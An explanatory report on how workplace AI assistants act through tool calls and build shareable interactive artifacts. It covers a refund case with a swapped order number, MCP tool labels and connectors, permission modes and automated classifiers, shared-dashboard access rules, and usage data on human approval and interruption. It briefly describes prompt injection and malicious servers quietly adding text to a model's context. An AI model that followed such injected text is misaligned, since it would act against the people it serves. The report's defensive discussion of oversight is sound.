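# Tool use and interactive artifacts in workplace AI assistants: reliability, oversight and accountability

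## How an assistant acts through tools

A workplace AI assistant is a large language model (software that produces text in reply to text) connected to an organisation's other software, such as its mail, files and order database. A few years ago these assistants mostly answered questions, but they now also look up and change records, send messages, and build documents, dashboards and small applications that colleagues go on to use. As well as misleading whoever believes a wrong answer, an assistant can now send a wrong payment, which a person then has to notice, reverse if that is still possible, and explain. Employers and regulators therefore care how reliably these systems work, who can oversee them, and who is accountable when they go wrong.

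An assistant acts only through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, written by the model, for surrounding software to carry out a named operation with given arguments. As Weber (2026) puts it in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, a language model "cannot act; it can only produce text." A model can write "I have refunded your £64" when no money has moved, or leave out any mention of a refund that did go through.

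### The loop

The software around the model is the harness. It runs the tool calls, applies permissions and returns results. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's guide to function calling, both written for developers, set out much the same cycle:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with a description of each available tool: its name, what it does, and which arguments it takes.
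2. The model writes a reply. This is either an answer in prose or one or more tool calls.
3. The harness checks each call. Does a tool of that name exist, do the arguments have the right form, do the permission settings allow it?
4. The harness runs the operation, or passes it to the program that can.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation as text and sends everything back to the model, which writes another call or finishes.

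An AI system that makes tool calls in such a loop, using each result to choose the next step, is an agent.

The model receives a tool's description and the results of its calls, but not the tool's code. A vague description therefore leads to bad calls. OpenAI suggests an "intern test", in which developers check whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model gets. It also advises developers to make fewer than about 20 functions available at the start of each turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion.

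The model also receives failures as text. If the refund system rejects a date or an amount, the harness passes the rejection to the model, which can try again with different arguments. *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting assistants to other software, distinguishes these errors from malformed requests, which a model is less likely to fix.

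For some tools, the company that built the model also runs the harness. Web search and code execution in Anthropic's interface run on Anthropic's servers, where one request may trigger several searches before the customer receives a reply. The customer's software usually receives information about a step only after it has run. For these tools, a business cannot use its own code to approve each step beforehand.

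### The refund case

In the refund case, a customer writes to a shop whose support assistant has four tools. She says her card shows two charges for one desk lamp. The assistant's calls might go as follows.

| Call | Arguments the model writes | Result it gets back | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| find_order | customer's email address | Order 7315, desk lamp, two charges of £64 | Reads only |
| read_policy | topic: duplicate charge | "Refund the second charge in full. Above £100, ask a supervisor." | Reads only |
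| issue_refund | order_id: 7315; amount: 64.00 | "Accepted, reference R-2208" | Changes a record and moves money; staff can cancel it until that night's payment run |
| send_email | customer's address; text saying the refund is on its way | "Sent" | Nobody can recall it; staff can only send a correction |

Suppose the model writes 7351 instead of 7315 in the third call, and 7351 is a stranger's order for £80. The refund system still returns "Accepted", because the number has the right form, the order exists, and the £64 refund is less than the stranger paid. The model then tells the first customer that her money is coming, and nothing in the loop registers an error. OpenAI offers developers a strict mode that makes calls reliably fit the declared form, but it would not catch this mistake because both order numbers fit that form.

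The error can also happen earlier. The customer may misquote the number, or find_order may return two orders and the model may pick the wrong one.

OpenAI advises developers to avoid having the model supply identifiers such as order numbers where possible. If the customer has already chosen the order from a menu, the model should call the refund function without an order number, and ordinary code should supply it. Where this applies, it completely prevents the model from entering the wrong number. It does not help much when a complaint arrives as free text, because something still has to work out which order the customer means.

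The Model Context Protocol (MCP) partly takes the opposite approach. Its July 2026 version dropped the session, the running memory of a connection, so a program that needs to relate one call to the next returns an identifier, which the model copies into later calls. Its maintainers found that this works better than state hidden in the connection, because the model can see the identifier (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That may be so, but more identifiers then pass through text that a model writes. The specification recommends that the receiving program verify on every call that the caller may use the identifier. That check would catch nothing in the refund case, because a support worker's account can refund any customer. The shop would have to add its own test, comparing the owner of the order with the person who complained.

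### Reading, changing and undoing

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the research, ranks actions by reversibility and potential impact, from read-only queries to irreversible operations such as payments. Low-risk calls can run with few checks, while high-risk ones should trigger further verification or require a person's confirmation.

To apply that, the harness needs information about how each tool behaves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool's developer attach four labels, which state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or additive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether it reaches outside parties (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026). The standard sets the most cautious default for each missing label, but many developers omit the labels, and assistant applications vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

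The label about repeating a call matters because the shop may pay a refund twice if the connection drops just after issue_refund has run and the harness tries again.

None of the four labels shows whether someone can undo an action. A refund adds a transaction and an email adds a message, so an author could honestly mark both as additive, but the email is the only step in the refund case that nobody can undo.

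The labels on tools are only hints. A tool labelled read-only can still delete files, so the maintainers tell applications to distrust labels from sources they do not already trust, and to rely on network controls or sandboxes (closed environments in which a program can reach only what its operator permits) for real guarantees. They add that the danger of a tool depends on which other tools are available alongside it. A tool that searches email is more dangerous when the assistant also has a tool that can send data out, partly because of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text it has read as an instruction.

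### Connectors, and whose account a call uses

The shop could write its four tools itself. An off-the-shelf assistant would more likely get them through a connector, a link that lets it read or change data in another application using a person's account.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has hosts, clients and servers. The host is the assistant application, which enforces consent and permissions. A client inside the host carries the messages, and the server is the program that offers the tools. The client requests a list of tools, the server returns their names and descriptions, and the client later sends a call in the standard form. A software company can therefore write one server that works with any assistant that supports the standard. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call, so a product can leave this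 out and still conform.

In Claude, Anthropic's assistant, a connector normally works with the permissions of the person using it. According to Anthropic, someone who cannot open a file in the source system cannot reach it through Claude either. This is a sensible limit for ordinary office work, but a high one, because most people's accounts can do much more than any single task needs. A support worker who can refund any order, for example, gives the assistant that same power.

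The exception is a custom connector with a shared credential, which is one login used for everyone. The connector can access whatever that login can access, regardless of who is using the assistant.

In shared chat channels, Anthropic has Claude use a person's own connectors only for that person's requests, and record the actions under that person's name. An administrator may also attach connectors to a channel, which give everyone who asks the same access. In the refund case, a refund made through the worker's own connector is recorded under the worker's name, even if the worker never looked at the order number.

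### Permission settings

Products have different menus, but most settings require a person's approval each time, apply a rule, run an automated check, or allow the action without a check.

When an assistant has to ask each time, the harness stops and shows a permission prompt, and a person approves or refuses the one proposed action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code, its agent for programmers, has a Manual mode that stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the refund case, a support worker would see the order number and the amount, and would have to notice two swapped digits. Whether people notice such errors is a question for experiments.

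On Claude's business plans, owners can set each connector action in advance to Always allow, Needs approval or Blocked for the whole organisation, and individual members cannot override the choice. The shop might always allow find_order and read_policy and require approval for its other two actions.

A line in the assistant's instructions, such as "never refund more than £100", influences what the model tends to write but does not block a larger refund. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code the software, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so no wording in a prompt changes what the software allows. The software checks each action in a fixed order: first against rules that forbid actions, then against the session's general mode, then against rules that allow actions. Only actions that these checks leave undecided go to a person or a custom check.

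An automated permission check uses a second model, instead of a person, to approve or block actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, this model is a classifier that reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar systems, or seem to stem from hostile text. If an expected verdict from Anthropic's servers does not arrive, Claude Code refuses the action. Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety". One reason may be that the grounds for blocking cover overreach and attack but not simple errors, so the classifier might well allow a requested refund with a transposed digit.

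Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode unless someone has chosen another mode. Organisations on Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode. Claude Code is a programming product, and office connectors have their own settings, but its default means that for many users another model now ordinarily reviews the assistant's actions.

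If there is no check, tool calls run immediately. Claude Code also has a mode for this, but rules that forbid calls still apply. Anthropic's browser assistant similarly lets a user allow all actions on a website, but the user still gets a prompt for downloading files, entering sensitive information and granting authorisations.

In plan mode, the user approves a whole course of action before any editing starts. An MCP server can also interrupt a call to request the user's confirmation. Since the July 2026 version, this no longer requires keeping a connection open. The shop's refund system could report that order 7351 belongs to somebody else and request confirmation before continuing. This seems to me the more promising place to check the refund, because the refund system has facts that the person at the prompt lacks.

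### Agents and workflows

Many products that vendors sell as agents are closer to workflows. In a workflow, as Weber describes it, people fix the sequence of steps in advance, perhaps with branches, and a model fills in some of the steps.

The shop could handle duplicate charges with a workflow in which a model reads the email and decides only whether it is a complaint about a double charge. If it is, ordinary code finds the customer's orders, checks whether one of them has two equal charges, refunds the second and sends a standard email. The order number never passes through the model, so the model cannot garble it. However, the workflow cannot help a customer whose second charge turns out to be a deposit, or one who has also moved and needs an address changed.

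An agent can cope with some unexpected results because the model picks each step after seeing the result of the last. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes agents from workflows by this loop of planning, acting and observing. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an assistant filing travel receipts. The expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap, and the assistant, which doesn't know the cap, pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again. Nobody scripted that step, so nobody could have tested it beforehand. An organisation that can do the job with a fixed sequence of steps loses little by using one.

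The term "agent" is used loosely. Weber applies it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, whether or not it runs in a loop, so readers can infer little about how a product works from that label.

### From research to office software

Xu traces the idea of acting through tools to a handful of research systems from 2022 and 2023: MRKL, which routed tasks to specialised tools; ReAct, which alternated written reasoning with tool calls; and Toolformer, in which a model learned tool use largely from examples it had generated itself. OpenAI launched a commercial interface, function calling, in June 2023 and renamed it "tools" late that year, according to Kommunicate, a chatbot vendor. Anthropic then created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose first version is dated 5 November 2024 (Model Context Protocol, 2024), and later gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation.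 By July 2026, MCP's maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main programming kits, though this figure measures software installations, not offices or users.

As of late 2026, the makers' documentation describes assistants that can do a fair amount of clerical work. Claude can search mail and files, send Slack messages, create and update entries in a task tracker, and show live dashboards in the conversation if a connector supplies them. OpenAI's guide for developers describes the same tool-calling loop for GPT-6 Astra, and its examples include issuing refunds for lost orders.

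For the large business suites, Weber relied on vendor documentation and some direct inspection. Microsoft's office copilot draws on the suite's applications and the firm's data, and the user decides what to keep, change or discard. SAP's assistant, Joule, creates purchase requisitions and changes purchase orders without the user opening the relevant applications. Salesforce's Einstein Copilot chooses from a library of preprogrammed actions. Vendor documentation shows what a product can do but not how often it does so correctly, and it may not cover oversight. Weber found no statement of whether users of Salesforce's copilot or Microsoft's Dynamics 365 Copilot confirm actions or can undo them.

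Across the 22 systems in the survey, Weber found that "copilot" usually meant a system that worked inside one application and had the user confirm each step. As vendors adopted the word "agent", their products shifted towards longer runs in which the model does the planning and the user sees only the outcome.

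## How interactive artifacts work

An interactive artifact is a page, document, dashboard or small application that an assistant makes and people can open, operate and share. Usually only the person who asked for a chat reply reads it, but a whole department may read an artifact, and some artifacts let readers change records in other systems. What readers see and what happens when they click depend mainly on where the artifact gets its data and whose account it uses to get it.

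### Three kinds of artifact

A fixed artifact contains everything it shows. An assistant writes a report, a set of slides or a page of charts, and the figures stay the same until somebody edits them. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* covers documents that a team can type into directly and slides that export to PowerPoint. A fixed artifact can still be interactive, with sliders or filters that work on the numbers already in it.

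A connected page fetches some of its data through connectors each time someone opens it. A board of open support tickets, for example, can show this morning's tickets instead of those from the day Claude built it.

An in-chat interface, such as a chart or form, appears in the conversation when the assistant calls a tool. The company that offers the tool writes the interface in advance, so the company can test it before anyone uses it. The model writes the code for fixed artifacts and connected pages on request, so often no one has tested a page before the first person opens it.

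Many pages combine fixed and changing content, such as a paragraph of fixed text above a chart that updates. Some also store data. Anthropic lets an artifact store up to 20 MB of text, either private to each user or shared with everyone who uses the page. The artifact's builder chooses which, so Anthropic tells people to check before they enter anything sensitive.

### MCP Apps

MCP Apps is an extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for in-chat interfaces. When MCP's maintainers proposed it in November 2025, servers could return only text and structured data, and each assistant application needed its own way to draw a chart. The extension went live on 26 January 2026, after joint work by people at Anthropic, OpenAI and MCP-UI, an open-source project that had pioneered the idea.

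Suppose a sales system offers a tool called show_deals. The steps are as follows.

1. The tool's description includes the address of an interface resource, which is a bundle of web-page code on the server.
2. The host (the assistant application) can fetch and inspect this bundle before any call runs. The bundle holds the layout but not the data, so the same one serves every call.
3. The model calls show_deals. The host displays the bundle in a sandboxed iframe, a frame within the page whose code has restricted permissions, and passes it the tool's result. The bundle draws the chart.
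4. The user clicks on a deal. The interface can respond by asking the host to run another tool call, for instance one that fetches the deal's details.
5. The interface can also add text to the model's context, such as "User selected option B", or send a follow-up message that moves the conversation on.

In an interactive artifact, a person's click can start a tool call and ordinary code fills in the arguments, whereas the model wrote every call in the loop described in the previous section. If a support worker in the refund case clicked on the duplicate charge in a list, the interface could pass order number 7315 straight to the refund system. This would prevent the model from swapping two digits, but the worker could still click on the wrong row.

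Model Context Protocol lists as an advantage that an interface can "quietly update the model's context for later", which means that the user may not see the text that shapes the model's next answer. This gives a carelessly built or malicious server another way to add text to the model's context, and the maintainers tell users to vet servers thoroughly before connecting them.

Hosts can log the messages they exchange with the interface, and they can require a person's approval for tool calls that start from a click. This approval step is optional for hosts, so clicking the same button may bring up a permission prompt in one assistant and run the tool immediately in another.

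Claude, Visual Studio Code and the open-source assistant Goose supported MCP Apps at launch, and ChatGPT followed that week. Microsoft 365 Copilot added support in early April 2026, according to Connell's *What are MCP Apps?* As of June, Microsoft listed tool calls from the interface as supported in Copilot. But Copilot supported only one of the four labels that developers can attach to a tool, the one for read-only tools, so it would not use a label marking a tool as destructive.

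### Whose account a shared page uses

Unlike a fixed page, a connected page uses someone's access when a colleague opens it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, every connector call from a published page uses the viewer's account, regardless of who published it.

Several rules follow from this or support it:

- Claude declares which connectors the page may call when it publishes the page, and the page cannot call any others.
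- Before the page's first connector call, the claude.ai website asks each viewer for permission. Someone who declines, or who has not connected the application in question, still gets the page but without its live sections.
- Two people who open the same page can see different data, because their accounts can reach different records.
- A page can have buttons with side effects, such as posting a message or updating a record. The action goes through the account of whoever presses the button.

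Anthropic applies the same rule to artifacts from ordinary Claude conversations. Under its general guide, artifacts also cannot use connector tools that need approval for each action. If the shop in the refund case requires approval for every refund, no artifact can offer a working refund button. The viewer approves the page's tools once, on first use, so any button that does work will then run its action without a separate prompt.

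### The dashboard example

Suppose a sales manager asks Claude for a dashboard of open deals, with live figures from the company's customer database and a "Mark as renewed" button beside each customer. She shares it with her staff. She can see all four regions in the database, but an employee in the North region can see only his own. The company's settings allow updates to customer records without approval each time.

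| | Sales manager | Employee in the North |
|---|---|---|
| On first opening | Approves the page's access to the customer database | Does the same for his own account |
| Total of open deals | £1,200,000, from four regions | £410,000, from the North only |
| A sentence Claude wrote while building the page | "West is £90,000 behind target" | The same sentence |
| On pressing "Mark as renewed" | The change goes through her account | The change goes through his account |

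Both totals are correct, and both may appear under the same heading, "Open deals". If the manager and the employee quote their figures in a meeting, they will have to work out why the figures differ. Anthropic advises makers to include a message in each live section for viewers who have not connected the right application. That would not help here, since the employee has connected it and his section is not empty. The manager would need to ask Claude to add a line listing the regions the total covers.

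The sentence about the West is a more serious problem. The viewer's-account rule applies only to calls the page makes when someone opens it. When Claude builds the page, it can use anything the maker's session can reach, and every viewer sees what it writes. The employee can therefore read a sentence based on the West's deals even though he cannot look them up. A manager who knows that viewers use their own access might well assume this could not happen.

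When the employee presses "Mark as renewed" for a customer in the North, the update goes through his account. The database would ordinarily record it under his name, even though the manager commissioned the button and Claude wrote its code. If his account can only read customer records, the database should refuse the change. Whether he or someone else is accountable for a wrong update is a legal and organisational matter.

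The manager may not see the change immediately. A page fetches data when it loads, and it may also refresh at intervals or when a viewer asks. Her browser keeps the last responses, so if she reopens the page, she sees her old figures until the new responses arrive.

### Versions, editors and comments

Each time Claude republishes a page, it creates a new version at the same address. The owner can choose which version viewers see or let the link always show the latest. If the link shows the latest, anyone with the page open sees it change in place. This is useful for a progress board, but a figure that someone has just copied from the page may no longer match it.

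People who receive a page can view it but cannot change it unless the owner gives them editing rights, which is possible on any paid plan. An editor gives Claude the page's address and asks for changes. If another editor has published in the meantime, Claude Code does not overwrite the newer copy, and Claude merges the changes before publishing.

Colleagues can also comment on a page, and those with editing rights can send a comment to Claude. Claude can reply on its own if the owner's permission mode allows it, but it stops after handling 60 such comments on one page within an hour. Viewers see the reply as coming from Claude "via" the owner, so the owner's name can appear beside a reply she has not read.

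In July 2026, Anthropic's documentation said that Claude Code asks for permission before it publishes a new artifact. Now, when a user types a request that leads to a new artifact, Claude Code publishes it without a permission prompt or a check by the classifier. The page stays private until its owner shares it, so the person now makes the decision when sharing the page rather than when publishing it.

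### Sharing limits and records

On the Team and Enterprise business plans, an owner can share a page with named colleagues or the whole organisation. Public links are off until an administrator turns them on. A separate setting, on by default for Team and off for Enterprise, allows email invitations to people outside the organisation. Anthropic's *Share artifacts* gives a limit of 50 outside users per artifact. Any part of the page that uses connectors does not work for these outside users.

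Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether a page connected to someone's apps can have a public link. The Claude Code documentation says it can, but that outsiders will see the page without its live sections. *Share artifacts* says that a connected artifact cannot have a link for outsiders. The two sources also differ on whether a person needs a Claude account to open a public link. One of them may be out of date. An administrator can test this with a harmless page.

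Organisations can set how long Anthropic keeps artifacts before deleting them automatically, with separate periods for private and shared ones. This limits how much old data is kept, but it could also delete a dashboard that a team still uses if whoever set the period was thinking of reports rather than tools.

The audit log records who published, shared or deleted each artifact, and administrators can retrieve the content of a particular version through a programming interface. Neither would show what figures the employee saw on a given day, because the page fetched them when he opened it and the stored version does not contain them. The log also does not record that he pressed the button, so an investigator would have to look for evidence of that in the customer database.

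Older artifacts have their own rules. Those made in Claude chats before 16 September 2026 still work, but when someone on a business plan shares one, viewers can also access the attachments and files in the original chat. A manager who uploaded a salary spreadsheet to make a chart could therefore share the spreadsheet with the chart. Anthropic's *Use live artifacts in Claude Cowork* covers artifacts made before 19 August in Cowork, a product that Anthropic has since been merging into Claude. Nobody can edit these in place or share them outside the organisation. A company that adopted artifacts early may well have both kinds in use.

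### A capture of work, or an application?

In July, Anthropic's documentation described an artifact as "a capture of work, not an application". It explained that an artifact was a single page with no backend (server program) and could not store what people typed into a form. The current version drops "not an application" but still calls an artifact a capture of work with no backend and tells people who need a hosted internal tool to run one on their own infrastructure.

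The distinction was sensible, but it is getting harder to apply. Anthropic's general guide now says that artifacts can store shared data, and that those that call Claude become "small apps". If sales staff update customer records from the dashboard every day, they are using it as an application, probably without the testing, maintenance and named owner the company would require of purchased software.

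### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's closest equivalent is ChatGPT Sites, which makes interactive websites and light applications. OpenAI released a preview to Enterprise and education customers on 2 June 2026. According to its help material, Sites still could not connect directly to live data in July, but it could by September. Each visitor now uses their own connected accounts and existing permissions, according to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*. This is the same rule as Anthropic's, so the sales dashboard would again show two totals. However, while building a Site, ChatGPT uses the maker's connections for the preview, so the manager would check the page against her own £1,200,000 total and would not see the employee's version.

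Unlike Anthropic's pages, Sites have a database and run code on OpenAI's servers, which gives editors more power. OpenAI's *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites* advises owners to invite only editors they trust with the live data, because an editor can inspect the database. Administrators decide which connected applications Sites can use, according to OpenAI's *Managing ChatGPT Sites for your workspace*.

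OpenAI also sells a Data agent, which queries company databases and builds dashboards that a team can edit, share and refresh. *Now everyone can put data to work* (OpenAI, 2026) states that queries respect the permissions of "the connected account". That wording does not specify whose account is used when someone refreshes a colleague's dashboard, so buyers should ask.

Google takes a different approach with Sheets canvas, which turns a spreadsheet into a dashboard, task board or other small application. Google's *Use Sheets canvas to visualize data in custom, interactive mini-apps* (2026) explains that the canvas has the same sharing settings as the spreadsheet, and that a change in one immediately appears in the other. If the manager put all four regions in one spreadsheet and shared it, she and the employee would at least see the same number, but the employee would see the full £1,200,000.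 She would need separate spreadsheets to keep the regions apart.

Google's Gemini app also makes canvases, which people share as snapshots through Google Drive. In May 2025, business users could not share canvas content (Google, 2025). A year later, Google's *Share chats, canvases, and generated media from the Gemini app* (2026) announced sharing that is on by default and follows the organisation's Drive policy. Where that policy lets people share files outside the organisation, they can now share canvases outside it too, although administrators who set the policy some years ago were presumably thinking about documents.

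Microsoft's App Builder makes small applications from a description in Microsoft 365 Copilot. As of January 2026 it was available only through an early-access programme, in English and in the United States. Its access rule is the simplest and the loosest. Anyone in the organisation who has Copilot and the link can use the application and see all its data, so the employee would again see every region. Microsoft asks people to share responsibly. The applications cannot call outside services, which prevents many harmful side effects. Makers cannot view the code, so a maker who suspects a wrong total can only test the application from outside or ask App Builder to fix it. Deleting an application immediately ends everyone's access, but its data remains in lists on an associated SharePoint site until someone deletes that site too.

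Loading a page's data through each viewer's own account protects records better than using a shared pool of data, provided that the accounts have sensible limits. However, viewers may then see different content on the same page, so a reviewer cannot check a single version on everyone's behalf.

### What changes in use

With a text-only assistant, people have to send another request each time they want to see the data differently. Examples from Model Context Protocol include "Sort by revenue" and "What's the detail on row 47?" With an interactive page, people sort the column or click on the row themselves. This is faster and avoids many small requests that the model might have misread.

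A model that answers twenty questions may get one wrong, but an error in an interactive page repeats. For example, if a filter selects deals by their entry date instead of their expected closing date, everyone who uses it gets the same wrong answer until somebody fixes it. The page also gives no explanation that users might question.

The other change is that an answer becomes a lasting object. Anthropic's *Claude Code now supports artifacts*, the launch announcement of June 2026, describes an engineer who starts investigating a fault before the morning meeting. Claude publishes a page with a timeline, the suspect code changes and an error chart, and she sends her team the link. By the time they meet, Claude has updated the page twice, and nobody needs to ask her to walk them through the findings. Anthropic presents this as saving time, and it surely does, but the walk-through was also when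 colleagues could ask what the engineer had ruled out and how sure she was.

People who open such a page see the same content but not the conversation that produced it, although Anthropic says they all have "the same context". Suppose the sales manager told Claude to leave out deals under £5,000 because they cluttered the chart. A finance officer who opens the link four months later sees a total with no sign of the exclusion, unless the manager asked for a note. If the page itself applies the filter, the officer could find it by having Claude read the page's source code, but she would first need a reason to doubt the total.

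## What records of real use show

Usage records can show how often people let an assistant act on its own, and the companies that run the models hold most of these records. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which customers' software uses to send requests to Claude, and a separate set of sessions from Claude Code.

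The tool calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine them only one at a time, along with the instructions and conversation before each call. This is because it has no reliable way to link separate requests into one piece of work. In Claude Code it can follow a whole session, but almost all of those sessions are for programming.

### A million tool calls

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in the sample. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percentage points at most. About 80% of calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible; Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer.

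At that rate, a company's assistants that make a million calls a month would take about 8,000 actions that nobody can undo, or more than 250 a day. Most of them are presumably harmless, since a correct email is just as irreversible as a wrong one.

The share of irreversible calls would be much higher than 0.8% in some offices. In the refund case, the assistant makes four calls and one of them sends an email, so at least a quarter of its calls are irreversible. A shop that handles 1,000 such complaints would send 1,000 emails in 4,000 calls, whereas a rate of 0.8% would mean only 32 irreversible calls. The gap arises because the 0.8% rate comes from a sample of individual calls. A programming agent may edit and test the same files hundreds of times in one job, and each edit counts as much as the shop's email. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents work with many sequential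 calls.

The 73% is the share of calls with a person in the loop, which is different from the share that somebody approved. A support worker who types a request and reads the reply only after the email has gone would probably count. Claude assigned the labels, and Anthropic checked some of them by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes found one where there was none, for example because the text contained a user's message that the software was only moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, but they cover only what the record contains. A customer's staff may review the results later in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

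Labels from a model are also hard to check at this scale. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study its usage data. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages. A badly worded question puts conversations in the wrong category, and the error is hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Some questions that worked well on a public collection of chats gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data in the February study either, and validated the labels on internal data where possible.

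Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending automatic meeting reminders scored 1.7 and 7.6. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored only 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic cannot tell whether those trades were real, and it believes that many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests. It advises readers to use the scores to compare actions, not as measurements, and the low risk score for cryptocurrency trading supports that advice.

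### From approving to interrupting

In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users turned on full auto-approval more often as they gained experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people interrupted about 9%. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

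Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude run, watch what it does, and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action.

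This is probably right for many programmers. But Anthropic sells the product, and the data have several other possible explanations, some of which the company itself raises.

Some users may simply have found the setting. If a product asks for approval by default, people who dislike the prompts will turn them off once they know how. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which analyzed 73,093 Reddit posts about an agent called OpenClaw, points to a possible motive. It found that oversight was little burden to users at the start and end of a run, but more of one when the agent stopped to ask in the middle. People may therefore turn off prompts because they find them tiresome, without trusting the agent any more than before. Claude Code's default has since changed to auto mode, so a new study would start from a different baseline.

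Interruptions may also have replaced refusals. A user who sees a permission prompt can stop a bad action by refusing it, but once the prompts are gone, the user has to interrupt Claude instead. The interruption rate could therefore rise even if people object no more often than before. Testing this would require counting refusals and interruptions together.

Experienced users may also attempt harder work, which needs more human input. Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000, people made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If these shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct Claude or add context in only about 3% of turns.

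Users who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The data on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. A clerk who used an assistant twice a week would need more than seven years to reach that number. Users who disliked the product had presumably left by then, so the rise in auto-approval may partly reflect who stays rather than how individual users change.

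The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a press account of the study, summarises it more sceptically, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. This is a little unfair in relative terms, since both rates roughly doubled, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Those figures follow one company over time and do not compare users by experience, but they suggest that people may well intervene less as the models improve.

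The bigger problem for office work is that people may interrupt too late to prevent a mistake. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. In the refund case, the assistant could refund the wrong order and send the email before the support worker finished reading the first line on the screen. A programmer who interrupts late can usually restore the old version of a file. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test, compare and review it before release. It adds that the shift to monitoring may be slower or different where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic's interruption rates don't measure how many interruptions came in time.

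Claude can also stop on its own to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. In the refund case, Claude would have no reason to stop over the swapped digits.

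### Less involvement in complex work

On the public interface, tool calls for complex tasks were less likely to have visible human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence. Anthropic could not test the second because it has no measure of how experienced users are on the public interface.

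Security testing may also account for some of the gap. Anthropic's other example of a highly complex task is autonomously finding unknown security flaws, and it suspects that many of the security-related calls in its data are evaluations. Nobody needs to approve each step of an automated test. If such tests make up much of the complex work, the 67% would understate how much people supervise complex work in ordinary business.

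### Workflows on n8n

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examines workflow designs instead of tool calls. It covers n8n, a platform where people automate jobs by connecting steps on a screen, such as "new email arrives", "ask a language model" and "send a Slack message". Users share these workflows as public templates, and the researchers collected 6,003 that involve a language model.

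Their software started at each model step and followed the connections for up to six further steps, looking for an external action such as sending a message. It then checked what came between the model step and that action.

| Between the model's output and an external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| Conditions or checks in software, but no person | 2,509 | 41.80% |
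| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No route to an external action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No model step that the software could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

Even among the 4,268 workflows with a route to an external action, just 3.9% had human approval. The rule for workflows with several routes was generous, since approval on one route put the whole workflow in the first row.

However, the software recognised human approval only if it found an approval step or an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval". Words such as "review" or "confirm" were not enough, so it may have missed some human checks. It could also miss a person who acts after the workflow ends. One template sorts incoming Gmail messages and saves suggested replies as drafts. Tang and colleagues regard this as preserving human control, because no reply goes out until somebody sends it. But the person who sends the reply is not a step in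 the workflow, so the software could classify a template like this as having no human approval.

Software can check a good deal without a person. In one invoice template, a model extracts the vendor and the amounts, and ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. Ambiguous cases go to a person on Slack, who can approve the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it. But the automated checks do not fully compare the extracted figures with the original invoice. If the model misread £1,200 as £1,700 and nothing else looked odd, the wrong amount could pass.

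Only 1,829 of the templates, about 30%, had any of the platform's error-handling settings, and the researchers could link those settings to the model's output in 684 of them. The most common settings were for continuing after an error or trying again, and neither would help with a well-formed but wrong answer.

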